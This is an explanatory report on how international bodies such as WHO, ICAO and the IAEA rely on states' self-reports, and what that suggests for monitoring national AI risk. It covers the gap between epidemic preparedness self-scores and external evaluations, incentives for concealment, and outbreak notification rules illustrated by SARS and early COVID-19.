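# International monitoring of national AI risk through state self-reporting

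## Why international bodies ask states to report on themselves

In state self-reporting, a government gives an international body its own account of a danger, an event or its ability to cope. International bodies learn much of what they know about dangers inside countries this way. The World Health Organization (WHO) asks governments how ready they are for epidemics. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, asks how they supervise their airlines, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks about nuclear plants and nuclear material. In August 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI), which raised the question of whether governments should report on AI risk in the same way.

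International bodies ask states to report on themselves because they need facts from inside sovereign states but usually have few staff and no right to enter a country and look. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, is an extreme case. It has 189 member states and no international organisation to implement it. A unit of four people in Geneva supports the meetings and handles the yearly exchange of information, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological …* (2025). The unit is too small to search every member state, but it can send each one a form.

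Better-funded treaties often rely on self-reporting too. In *Information and International Agreements*, Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) coded a random sample of 235 treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Of these, 134 set up a system for monitoring compliance, and 76 expressly provided for collecting data on compliance. Among those 76, members supplied the data in 91% of the economic treaties, 76% of the environmental ones, 67% of those on security and 42% of those on human rights. Three quarters of the self-reporting treaties on economics and on human rights did not name anyone to verify what members report. The paper is a draft and this last count covers only 53 treaties, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The paper also covers only what treaties say, and practice can go further.

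### Four ways to monitor risk

International bodies have options other than asking governments. In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (The Global Observatory, September 2025), Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University sorted the UN's methods by who collects and who analyses the data.

| Approach | Who collects | Who analyses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Global assessment by the UN | UN | UN | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
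| 2. National assessment by the UN | UN | UN, country by country | Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which grades hunger in vulnerable countries |
| 3. National self-assessment, reported upward | National body | National body first; the UN then compiles | WHO's monitoring of epidemic risks |
| 4. National assessment informed by the UN | UN | National body | World Bank's Climate Change Knowledge Portal, an open data hub |

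The third approach, state self-reporting, costs the UN less than the second because governments do most of the work. Fournier-Tombs lists other advantages. National bodies know their own laws and circumstances, so they can adapt global guidelines to fit. Governments that assess their own risks may take more responsibility for managing them. The UN can also combine many national reports into a fuller picture than it could produce alone.

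Some evidence from human rights monitoring supports the point about responsibility. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) cites research that associates states' reporting to human rights bodies with better rights practices. This is only an association, but it suggests that writing a report can matter even when nobody learns much from reading it.

However, Fournier-Tombs expects the quality of national assessments to vary, which leaves gaps in the global view. Governments may also apply the same method differently, so that their results cannot be combined. The central body then has to oversee them closely, which reduces the saving. Reports may arrive late or incomplete because of slow bureaucracy or low priority. These are all failures of competence or diligence. Her list does not include the possibility that a government understands its problem but would rather others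 did not know about it.

The classification is also limited because it groups WHO, ICAO and the IAEA under the third approach, although ICAO also sends its own auditors and the IAEA its own inspectors. Asking who collects and who analyses the information is useful, but one also has to ask what the state reports and whether anyone checks it.

### What states report and who checks it

A *capacity report* is a periodic account of how well a state can prevent or manage a kind of harm. WHO's *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting* explains that the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on preparing for and reporting outbreaks, require one every year, known as SPAR. A *notification* is a prompt report that a dangerous event has or may have occurred, such as the first cases of a new disease. A *declaration* states what materials, sites or activities a state has.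 Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have until 15 April each year to declare, among other things, laboratories, biological defence programmes and vaccine factories. Some governments also draw up a *ranking of national hazards*, which orders what could go wrong at home by likelihood and damage.

These reports fail separately. A state can file an accurate capacity report in March and hide an outbreak in April.

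The checks differ mostly in how far the reporting state controls the evidence:

- **Desk questions.** Staff read the report and write back for more. ICAO sent formal requests of this kind to four states between 2022 and 2024.
- **Peer review.** Other governments or their experts examine the report, as they do for nuclear power plants under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS).
- **Invited mission.** Outside experts visit because the state asked them to. A state with something to hide need not ask.
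- **Audit.** An international body's own team examines the state against a fixed standard and issues findings. ICAO does this through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP).
- **Inspection.** Inspectors go to particular sites and compare what they find with what the state declared. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 locations.

*Verification* means checking a report against evidence that the reporting state does not fully control. Much review is not verification by this definition, because twenty governments may read a national report closely and still have only the facts its writers included.

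Koremenos and Raustiala suggest that the check a problem needs depends on how easily others can detect the facts. Everyone can detect a nuclear test above ground, so states can watch for one themselves. An importer knows when a foreign government has put up an unfair trade barrier and will complain, so a treaty can rely on complaints, which they call "fire alarms". Hardly anyone comes across a secret chemical weapons plant by chance, so for hidden facts like this they expect "police patrols", meaning regular searches by a central authority. Self-reporting alone is therefore weakest where the facts are hardest for outsiders to see.

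Even international inspections depend on the cooperation of the state being inspected. ICAO (2025) told its member governments that states had ten safety activities and 34 security activities postponed in 2022–24. States asked to postpone about 30% of its security audits. Many requests came so late that ICAO could not prepare another state's audit in time and had to cancel. Its safety and security audit programmes also rely increasingly on voluntary funding and staff on loan, largely from the governments they audit. The IAEA has much stronger legal powers, but these are also limited in practice. After the military attacks on Iran in 2025, the agency received no accounting reports from Iran on nuclear material up to 3 September, and its inspectors had almost no access (IAEA, 2025).

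### Risk and capacity

Most of these systems collect reports on capacity, which is only one element of risk, though people often describe them as reporting "risk". UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), the standard definition from the UN's disaster agency, makes risk a function of hazard (what could happen), exposure (who and what is in its way), vulnerability (how easily they come to harm) and capacity (how well the society can cope).

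The organisations are fairly clear that these assessments measure capacity. In its notes on the yearly health report, the United Nations (2024) describes the tool as capturing "the level of self-assessed national capacities". ICAO likewise says its safety audits focus on a state's capability in safety oversight. Confusion tends to arise when someone reads a high score as a sign of low danger. Two countries with equally good laboratories and emergency plans could have identical capacity scores, but if only one has crowded live-animal markets and a busy international airport, an epidemic is much more likely to start there.

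Capacity is probably also easier to ask about than risk. A ministry can count its laboratories and list its laws, but it may lack the data and methods to estimate how likely a disaster is, and the answer may embarrass it.

### When honesty pays

A simple rule helps in thinking about motive. It is only an aid, and it treats a government as a single calculating person, which no government is. Suppose a state knows of a danger at home. If it reports, it bears a cost of disclosure *C*, such as lost trade and tourism, and receives help worth *H*. If it conceals, it pays nothing unless someone finds out. That happens with probability *p* and brings a penalty *F*, which includes the lost trade as well as the damage to its reputation. Honesty is then the cheaper course when

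*C* − *H* < *p* × *F*

Take some invented numbers, in millions of dollars. Disclosure costs 100, help is worth 30, the chance of exposure is one in four, and the penalty is 200. Honesty costs 70 and concealment costs 50 on average, so the state keeps quiet. A large enough change in any one of help, detection or penalty reverses the answer:

| Case | Net cost of honesty | Expected cost of concealment | Cheaper course |
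|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 − 30 = 70 | 0.25 × 200 = 50 | Conceal |
| Help rises to 60 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 0.25 × 200 = 50 | Report |
| Chance of exposure rises to 0.4 | 100 − 30 = 70 | 0.4 × 200 = 80 | Report |
| Penalty rises to 300 | 100 − 30 = 70 | 0.25 × 300 = 75 | Report |

The chance of exposure, the penalty and the offer of help are not interchangeable. If the chance of exposure falls to one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 7,000 before a state does better by reporting honestly, and no international body can impose a penalty that large. A state gains by reporting if the help it receives is worth more than what it loses by disclosing, even if nobody could ever catch it hiding something. Generous help also tempts states to exaggerate their need, so the body that gives it needs some proof.

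The effect of a penalty also depends on what it punishes. Punishing a state for a bad but honest report raises *C* and encourages silence, while punishing concealment raises *F* and discourages silence. *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* models a government with private and imperfect evidence of an outbreak and reaches a compatible result, that some sanctions discourage reporting and others do not.

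Meningitis reporting in Africa suggests that states report less when they expect reporting to harm them and more when they expect it to bring help. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines what 54 African countries reported to WHO. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. Countries that reported cases now had reason to fear that Saudi officials would single out their citizens. Afterwards, an additional 5% of the countries stopped reporting cases each year, compared with the earlier trend. From 1996, a new international scheme supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show an epidemic, and about 6% more of the countries reported each year. Reports of measles, which neither change affected, showed no similar shifts.

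The drop after 1988 was also much steeper outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of epidemics. Nobody would have believed a country in the belt that suddenly claimed to have no cases, which means its *p* in the rule was high. Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that this kind of study cannot prove cause. For example, WHO standardised its reporting method when the vaccine scheme began, though the researchers doubt that this explains the whole rise. When they used measles as a comparison, the evidence for the earlier fall became weaker, but the evidence for the later rise remained strong.

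The rule does not account for ignorance, since a government can conceal only what it knows. But incentives probably also affect what a government knows. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that a country with little reason to report outbreaks will not put much effort into looking for them.

### Frontier AI and its cross-border dangers

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the term covers different systems from year to year. Because a general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, analysing documents and helping with chemistry, its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) traces the dangers of frontier AI to two sources, malicious use and malfunction.

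An AI system built or used in one country can cause harm in another. A company may train a system in one country, and a criminal in a second may use it over the internet to disable a hospital's computers in a third. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation may therefore not be enough to protect people even inside the country that adopts it. In July 2026 the UN's new scientific panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the panel's 40 experts flagged cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud, all of which cross borders easily. The panel assesses evidence but cannot make or enforce rules.

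Governments have good reason to want facts about AI systems in other countries, but the governments of those countries may have reason to withhold them. Ho and colleagues point out that AI brings large geopolitical benefits, and that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. A state that sees its AI industry as a strategic asset will be very reluctant to admit that something has gone wrong there.

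## Epidemic preparedness: self-scoring and outside evaluation

Epidemic preparedness allows an unusually direct test of state self-reporting, because many governments have scored themselves in the same year that outside experts scored them. Both sets of scores rate a country's capacity to handle outbreaks. States report actual outbreaks under separate rules.

### The yearly self-assessment

Article 54 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) requires states to report on how they carry out the regulations, and leaves the method to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states. The Assembly chose self-assessment, and from 2010 to 2017 governments answered a long questionnaire. All 196 states used it at least once, according to WHO's *IHR (2005): States Parties self-assessment annual reporting tool*. The State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting tool (SPAR) replaced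 the questionnaire in 2018.

The current edition, WHO's *State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting Tool* (2021), covers 15 capacities, such as laboratories, surveillance, financing and food safety. Each capacity has between one and five indicators, which makes 35 in all. For every indicator, officials choose the one level from 1 to 5 that best describes their country. WHO then converts the level to a percentage:

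score = (level ÷ 5) × 100

Level 3 is therefore worth 60 and level 4 is worth 80. The score for a capacity is the average of its indicators, so a capacity with one indicator at level 3 and another at level 4 scores 70. The overall score is usually the plain average of the capacities.

The indicator for early warning surveillance, which is about picking up an outbreak in its first days, has these levels:

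| Level | What the country has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No national surveillance guidelines, or guidelines still in preparation | 20 |
| 2 | Guidelines that are not yet in use; surveillance works, but without systematic immediate or weekly reports | 40 |
| 3 | Guidelines in use at national level, with immediate and weekly reports | 60 |
| 4 | The same at national and intermediate level, for example in the provinces | 80 |
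| 5 | Guidelines in use down to local level, in a system that the country regularly tests, reviews and improves | 100 |

The scale gives 20 points even to a country with no guidelines. When capacity scores are averaged, the one food safety indicator counts as much as the five laboratory indicators combined.

A country may claim a level only if it meets every condition for that level and for all the levels below. In WHO's example, a country that fully meets levels 1, 3, 4 and 5 but only part of level 2 has to report level 1. The rule is strict, but the officials who fill in the form also decide whether their country has met each condition.

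In some countries a single official may do this alone, and the form has a box for that case. Sierra Leone has a more elaborate process, which *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* (Njuguna, Vandi and colleagues, 2023) describes. At the end of each year, officials from human health, animal health, the environment and national security meet for two or three days, with support from WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other partners. The participants split into groups, each covering three to five technical areas. Each group goes through the indicators, discusses what has changed over the year and asks what evidence supports each score. On the last day, a representative of each area proposes scores to all the participants, who settle them by consensus.

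Officials at the workshop have to defend their scores in front of other ministries. But the participants are still largely judging their own work, and the visiting partners help pay for some of that work. The scores are useful at home even if no one in Geneva reads them. At the start of the next year, the government uses them to pick a few activities in each area that would help it reach the next level. It chose 52 in 2019 and 73 in 2022.

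WHO reviews the reports with its regional and country offices, compiles a global report for the Assembly and puts the scores online. The reporting software catches data entry errors. WHO's account of the process does not include a visit to check the answers.

The averages also depend on which states report. *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* reports that the average in WHO's Western Pacific region rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023. The number of states reporting fell from 22 to 19, then rose to 26. Kiribati, for instance, did not report in 2022 and scored itself at 40% in 2023, when Japan scored itself at 99%. Much of the rise and fall in the average may therefore reflect changes in which states reported.

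Governments have reasons to score themselves high or low. The United Nations uses the self-assessed score as an official indicator for its Sustainable Development Goals, so a higher score counts as progress. A low score can help a government show that it needs money. Sierra Leone's yearly plan, which starts from the scores, is also its main tool for raising funds.

### The Joint External Evaluation

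Many of the panels that reviewed the response to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 concluded that self-scores did not necessarily reflect a country's capacity accurately, as Tsai and Turbat recount in *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations* (2020). Only 60 countries sent WHO a self-assessment in 2014. In May 2015 the World Health Assembly decided to combine self-assessment with peer review and voluntary outside evaluation. WHO introduced the resulting Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in February 2016.

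A Joint External Evaluation (JEE) begins when a government asks for one. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. The country's own experts first score it on the JEE indicators, of which the 2018 edition had 49 in 19 technical areas. A WHO-led team of outside specialists then spends a week in the country reviewing strengths, weaknesses and scores with the national experts. The final report, which is made public, gives the scores and recommends priorities. The government is then supposed to produce a national action plan. Sierra Leone, the sixth country to volunteer, estimated that its plan for 2018–2022 would cost $291 million.

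WHO recommends a JEE every four or five years but cannot require one. Poor and middle-income countries have taken it up much more than rich ones. This may be partly because the evaluation leads to a costed plan that donors can support, which matters less to a government that can pay for its own laboratories.

The JEE comes closer to verification than SPAR because outside evaluators can question the evidence and overrule a score. But they still depend on the host country for most of what they see, and they have its self-assigned scores from the start.

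Neither assessment ranks a country's hazards. Governments can do that with a separate WHO tool, the Strategic Tool for Assessing Risks (STAR), which WHO (2023) lists alongside SPAR in its benchmarks for health emergency capacities. SPAR addresses risks in one indicator, where officials state whether they have an emergency plan that accounts for the country's risks. A government can score 100 on that indicator without telling WHO what those risks are.

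### How far apart the scores are

Suppose a country has written surveillance guidelines and sent them to all its provinces. Its officials choose level 4 for early warning surveillance, worth 80 points. The visiting experts ask to see the provinces' weekly reports and find that half of the provinces never send any. Level 4 requires these reports, so the experts choose level 3, worth 60 points. The two scores differ by 20 points even though nobody lied.

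Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, suggest that many real differences between self-scores and outside evaluations arise because officials may give themselves credit for having a capacity, while outside teams want to see it working.

Early comparisons found large gaps between self-assessments and outside evaluations. Tsai and Katz (2018), in *Measuring Global Health Security*, compared scores for the 32 countries that had both a published JEE and a self-assessment from the same year. The JEE scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on the five-point scale, or 20 to 30 points out of 100.

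Bishowkarma and colleagues had much more data. Experts at WHO headquarters first identified which SPAR and JEE indicators measured the same thing. The researchers then subtracted the outside score from the self-score whenever a state had completed both assessments in the same calendar year from 2016 to 2023. This gave 1,445 matched pairs from 108 evaluations in 93 states. Self-scores were 13.2 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 10.3 to 16.0).

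A gap of 13.2 points is about two thirds of a level. Governments would show this gap if they scored themselves one level higher than outside evaluators did on two out of every three indicators and gave the same score on the rest.

Countries and their evaluators disagreed most in the middle of the scale, between 40 and 80, partly because countries near the top or bottom have less room to disagree. Outside teams tended to confirm low self-scores, so a government that admits to having little capacity is probably telling the truth. A government that gives itself a 70 could well be a level lower.

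The average also hides a large change over time:

| Period | Evaluations | Matched indicators | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | 52 | 11 | 20 points |
| February 2018 to December 2020 | 31 | 9 | 8 points |
| January 2021 to June 2022 | 3 | 10 | Slightly wider, but from only three states |
| July 2022 to December 2023 | 22 | 28 | 6 points |

In the last period, self-scores and outside evaluations showed no statistically significant difference on 25 of the 28 indicators. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because with only 22 evaluations, a real difference on a single indicator could easily be missed. Self-scores were also 6 points higher overall.

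The three indicators that still differed concern infection control in health care, surveillance of infections that patients catch there, and the national focal point, the office that communicates with WHO in an emergency. The wording of the focal point indicator may explain some of the difference in its scores. To reach level 4, the office must be "sufficiently organized, resourced and positioned within the government", and a ministry and a visiting expert can easily disagree about what is sufficient.

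### Why the gap narrowed

The simplest explanation is that WHO improved the form. The old questionnaire had 256 questions and no five-level scale, so researchers had to convert its results before they could compare them with a JEE. Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour (2019), in *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, looked at the years on either side of the change:

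| Year | Form | Average self-score | Average JEE score | Correlation between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Old questionnaire | 75% | 56% | 0.59 |
| 2018 | SPAR | 53.2% | 52.6% | 0.87 |

Self-scores fell by about 22 points in one year while the outside scores hardly changed. Real capacity cannot have fallen that far so quickly, so most of the drop must come from either the new form or the countries using it. Something similar happened in Sierra Leone, where officials also score the country each year on the JEE indicators. Their score for human health rose from 44% in 2018 to 57% in 2020, then fell to 51% in 2021 when they switched to a stricter edition of the indicators.

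Differences in wording also explain part of the remaining gap. Razavi and colleagues compared the 2018 editions of the two tools and matched 23 of SPAR's 24 indicators to the JEE. In ten of those matches, SPAR tended to require less detail. For example, SPAR had one indicator for communicating with the public in an emergency, while the JEE had five. A country could therefore report honestly and still reach a higher level on SPAR than on the JEE.

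However, the near-perfect agreement of 2018 did not last. Kandel and colleagues found a gap of only half a point that year, while Bishowkarma and colleagues found a gap of 8 points for 2018 to 2020 and attribute the difference to the later data. If that is right, the gap widened again even though the form stayed the same. Agreement in Europe also worsened in the most recent editions, although European governments used the same improved wording as everyone else.

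Governments may also have become more candid. Tsai and Turbat found that self-scores fell on every item between 2016 and 2017, before WHO changed the questionnaire. The average for surveillance fell from about 88 to 83, and for legislation from about 82 to 73, although more countries reported in the second year. They suggest that governments had learned the evaluators' standards or expected a visit from outside experts. They also mention that a lack of funding may have reduced real capacity. The timing fits greater candour, but a government would also lower its score if it had only just understood the standard.

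The gap may also have closed because the two scores influence each other, which would be less reassuring. Evaluators see the host's scores first and may be reluctant to move far from them. If that reluctance had closed the gap, the outside scores should have risen towards the self-scores. In Kandel and colleagues' figures they fell slightly, which counts against this explanation, though the countries evaluated in the two years were probably different.

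It is harder to rule out that JEE scores influence SPAR scores. A government that hosts a JEE in the spring can copy the evaluators' scores into its SPAR at the end of the year. Copying was difficult when the questionnaire had 256 questions, but it is easy now that both tools use the same five levels. The comparisons match scores by calendar year and do not separate out the countries that filled in SPAR first. Some of the recent agreement may therefore show only that governments accepted the evaluators' scores. That would be a good result for those countries, but it would not make self-scores more reliable in countries that have never had an evaluation.

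Finally, the countries evaluated changed over time. The 108 evaluations covered 93 states, so only 15 were repeat visits, and most of the fall in the gap comes from comparing early volunteers with later ones. South-East Asia had the widest average gap, at 22.9 points, and 70% of its evaluations took place in 2016–17. Europe had the narrowest, at 8.0, and only a third of its evaluations took place in those years. With so few countries, the effects of region and period are hard to separate. A study of the same states under the old and new forms would be much more convincing.

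Better indicators remain the most likely reason for the large drop around 2018. The later fall from 8 points to 6 is small enough that a different mix of countries could have caused it.

These comparisons don't show how large the gap would be in countries that have not invited evaluators. In 2021, 184 states submitted a self-assessment (SPAR), but only three supplied a matching external evaluation (JEE) in the 18 months from January 2021. Governments that exaggerate the most have the least reason to ask for an evaluation, so the average gap among volunteers may understate the average for all states.

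WHO runs both assessments, and WHO staff wrote both of the studies that found the gap narrowing. Kandel and Chungong worked on both studies. Bishowkarma and colleagues disclose their affiliation and say that the views are their own. Their early figure of 20 points agrees with what Tsai and Katz found from outside WHO. The later improvement still needs independent confirmation, especially because WHO staff decided which indicators to match.

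Even perfect agreement between self-scores and outside scores would not prove that they were right. Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard exists for measuring these capacities, and both scores depend on which people assign them.

### Transparency and the size of the gap

Open societies might have smaller gaps, because journalists and opposition parties can expose a false score. Tsai and Turbat tested this with 74 countries that had published JEE reports. They used Freedom House's civil liberties ratings to measure transparency, and divided the countries by whether their gap was above or below the average.

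Contrary to the researchers' expectations, countries at both ends of the civil liberties scale were more likely to have a large gap. When the researchers adjusted for human development, measured by a UN index of health, education and income, civil liberties no longer had a statistically significant effect. More developed countries had about three times the odds of a large gap (odds ratio 3.18, 95% confidence interval 1.71 to 5.93).

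Tsai and Turbat think the gap has different causes in different countries. Rich, free countries have many experts of their own, who may read the standards differently from the visiting evaluators. Some countries with few civil liberties and low development had for years given themselves 100 on more than 80% of the items. That looks much more like exaggeration, or officials not taking the form seriously, than a difference of interpretation.

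The finding on development may hold only for the early years of the JEE. In the longer dataset of Bishowkarma and colleagues, the average gap was almost the same in high-income countries (11.0 points) as in low-income ones (11.5), and wider in middle-income countries. The finding on civil liberties has a more basic weakness, because the most secretive governments can stay out of the comparison by never inviting a JEE. It therefore doesn't show that transparency makes no difference to honest reporting.

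### Whether the scores predict outcomes

A self-score could be too high and still be useful if countries with higher scores handle disease better. Research from before COVID-19 gave some support to this. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* (Satria, Tsai and Turbat, 2022) cites a study of cross-border disease events between 2010 and 2016, in which a 10% increase in capacity scores was associated with 14% to 20% fewer events.

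Tsai and Tipayamongkholgul (2020), in *Are countries' self-reported assessments of their capacity for infectious disease control reliable*, examined 907 outbreak reports from 2016. They treated an outbreak as well controlled if it affected only animals, or if it reached people but appeared only on ProMED-mail, a non-governmental alert service, with no sign of spread to other regions. They ranked an outbreak as worst if WHO had listed it in its outbreak news. The odds of a bad result were 7.83 times as high in countries with low self-scores as in those with high self-scores when using the 2016 scores, and 2.23 times as high when using the 2017 scores.

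These figures are weak evidence that the scores predict anything. WHO may list an outbreak because the government reported it promptly, which would make an honest country look bad. With the 2017 scores, the raw counts link low scores to better results, since low-scoring countries had 31% of the well-controlled outbreaks and only 22% of the worst ones. The link between low scores and bad results appears only after the researchers adjust for other differences between countries, such as development and international travel, and it changes a lot from one year's scores to the next.

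*Learning from COVID-19* (Santalucia, Sorrentino and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies that compared countries' SPAR scores with their COVID-19 outcomes. Countries with higher scores generally had fewer cases and deaths, and their cases rose more slowly. This association faded as the pandemic went on, and some countries with high scores had high total death rates. A country's laboratories and emergency plans may matter most in the first weeks, before vaccines, public behaviour and political decisions become more important.

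In *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19*, Satria and Tsai (2025) compared SPAR scores with how 80 countries fared in 2021. They built a "resilience score" from 0 to 12, with up to four points each for the state of the epidemic, reopening and quality of life. On their own, SPAR scores were related to all three. Once the researchers allowed for civil liberties and government effectiveness, SPAR scores were still related to the total score and to quality of life, but no longer to the state of the epidemic or to reopening.

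Satria and Tsai conclude that SPAR fails to predict disease control because it leaves out social questions, such as how to balance restrictions against people's freedom and livelihoods. They propose a new indicator for whether a government discusses such choices with the public before a crisis. The indicator may be sensible, but their results do not show that SPAR predicts poorly because it lacks one. Their quality-of-life measure combines happiness, peacefulness, economic growth and human development. Most of these were in place long before 2021, so the measure's association with SPAR scores may only mean that prosperous, stable countries also report high capacity.

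The measure of the epidemic was also crude. It had four parts, and a country got one point or none on each, depending on which side of the average it fell. Two of the parts, tests per case and cases per test, are reciprocals of each other. Data like these could easily hide a real relationship with SPAR. The study gives no good reason to trust SPAR as a forecast, but it cannot show that capacity was irrelevant.

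Any comparison with recorded cases and deaths can also mislead, because countries with weak surveillance miss many of them. A poorly prepared country can appear to have had a mild epidemic, while a well-prepared one counts nearly all of its cases and deaths. Using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number for the time of year, avoids part of this problem. Satria and Tsai considered doing so but lacked the data for enough countries.

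Self-scores rose in 98 of 154 countries between 2019 and 2020, although Satria and colleagues had predicted that governments would mark themselves down once COVID-19 exposed their weaknesses. High-income countries were the largest group among the 56 whose scores did not rise. The researchers suggest that poorer countries had invested in new capacity while richer ones had judged themselves more strictly. Both explanations are plausible, but it is impossible to tell from the self-scores alone whether a country improved or scored itself more generously, and the pandemic had made it much harder for outside teams to visit and check.

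## Outbreaks: the duty to tell other countries quickly

Capacity scores suggest how well a country might handle an outbreak, but other governments also need to know when one has started, and the IHR rely on notification for this. The current rules took shape after China was slow to report SARS in 2003, and they give governments a day or two to act. That period begins only when someone has noticed the disease and told the authorities.

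### What a state must report

Every state must have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The office sends urgent messages to WHO and gathers information from hospitals, border posts and other parts of government, according to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

Officials assess each event with a decision tool in Annex 2 of the regulations, which has four questions:

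1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If two answers are "yes", the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, as WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains. States must always notify WHO of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. Officials must always go through the four questions for a second group of diseases, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola.

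The tool does not require a diagnosis. Several unexplained deaths among nurses at one hospital would be both serious and unexpected, which is enough to require notification. The fourth question is awkward for a government worried about its trade, because its duty to tell other countries grows stronger as they become more likely to close their borders.

The 24 hours run from the assessment, and Article 6 sets no limit on how long the assessment may take, so a ministry can spend weeks on it and still meet the deadline. Under a separate annex, states are expected to build the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Russia and the United States all proposed adding a 48-hour limit to Article 6, according to a compilation by WHO (2023). The text that states adopted in 2024 does not include one.

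### When WHO hears from someone else

Article 9 lets WHO use reports from other sources, such as doctors, newspapers and websites. A government that learns of a danger in another country from a sick traveller or contaminated goods also has a duty to tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. This works like the "fire alarms" that Koremenos and Raustiala describe.

WHO must then ask the state concerned about the report before acting on it. Under Article 10, the state has 24 hours to reply, or at least acknowledge the request, and to provide any information it has. WHO also offers to help assess the danger, which may include a visit. If the state refuses this help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments, taking the state's views into account.

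The regulations call this process "verification", which is misleading because they define the word as the state's own confirmation to WHO of what is happening on its territory. That is another self-report, and a government that hid an outbreak can also deny it when WHO asks. Unless the state lets a team in, WHO can check the answer only against evidence it has from elsewhere.

It is hard to tell how often states meet the deadline. At the World Health Assembly in 2026, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked WHO for more information on requests that had gone unanswered for more than 24 hours, and on the reasons.

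### An imaginary outbreak

Suppose that on 1 March a district hospital admits six people with severe pneumonia, and two of their nurses then fall ill.

| Date | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The hospital admits the first patients | No international deadline applies yet |
| 6 March | The district tells the health ministry | The ministry should be able to assess the report within 48 hours |
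| 8 March | Officials answer "yes" to questions 1 and 2 and are unsure about 3 and 4 | Two "yes" answers require notification |
| 9 March | The focal point notifies WHO | The 24-hour deadline is met |

WHO hears about the outbreak eight days after the first admissions. The ministry does everything on time, and most of the delay comes from the district.

Now suppose the minister fears for the tourist season and orders silence on 8 March. On 12 March a traveller from the district falls ill in a neighbouring country, which tells WHO the next day. WHO asks the first government about it and should have an answer by 14 March. If the government admits the outbreak, its silence has delayed the news by five days. If it replies that the patients have ordinary influenza, WHO can offer to send experts but cannot send them without the government's consent. If the government refuses, WHO can warn other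 states.

### SARS, 2002–2003

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong, on 16 November 2002. By late January 2003 provincial experts had investigated the disease and written a report for hospitals, but officials told neither the public nor WHO. Under Chinese rules at the time, an outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry, or a body it authorised, announced it.

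On 10 February WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong in a week. WHO asked the government about it, and the next day the government reported 305 cases and five deaths. On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. Other guests caught the disease and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, but its experts did not get permission to visit Guangdong until 2 April.

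The official figures for Beijing were also wrong. In early April Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that the capital's military hospitals had many more SARS patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the government raised its count of cases in Beijing from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor. By the time the epidemic ended in July, SARS had infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774.

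China's silence did not break the IHR, because the version then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments had agreed in 1995 to revise it but moved slowly until SARS. The Assembly adopted the new regulations in May 2005. States must now report any dangerous event, whatever the disease. Articles 9 and 10 gave WHO a formal right to take unofficial reports to a government and ask for an explanation, as it had done with China in February 2003. In terms of the simple rule for when honesty benefits a state, the revision mainly raised the chance of exposure.

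### COVID-19, 2019–2020

The first large test of the new rules against a novel coronavirus also came from China.

| Date | In China | At WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 24–27 December 2019 | A Wuhan hospital sends a patient's sample to a private laboratory, which finds signs of a new coronavirus. Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another hospital, reports unusual pneumonia cases | No known report |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices, which leak online | No known report |
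| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases on its website | WHO's China office finds the announcement. Headquarters picks up a post about the outbreak on ProMED, the alert service, and Taiwan sends an email asking for information |
| 1 January 2020 | Wuhan closes a seafood market linked to many of the cases, and police announce action against eight people for spreading rumours | WHO asks China for information |
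| 3 January | Officials report 44 cases to WHO | WHO receives its first information directly from the government |
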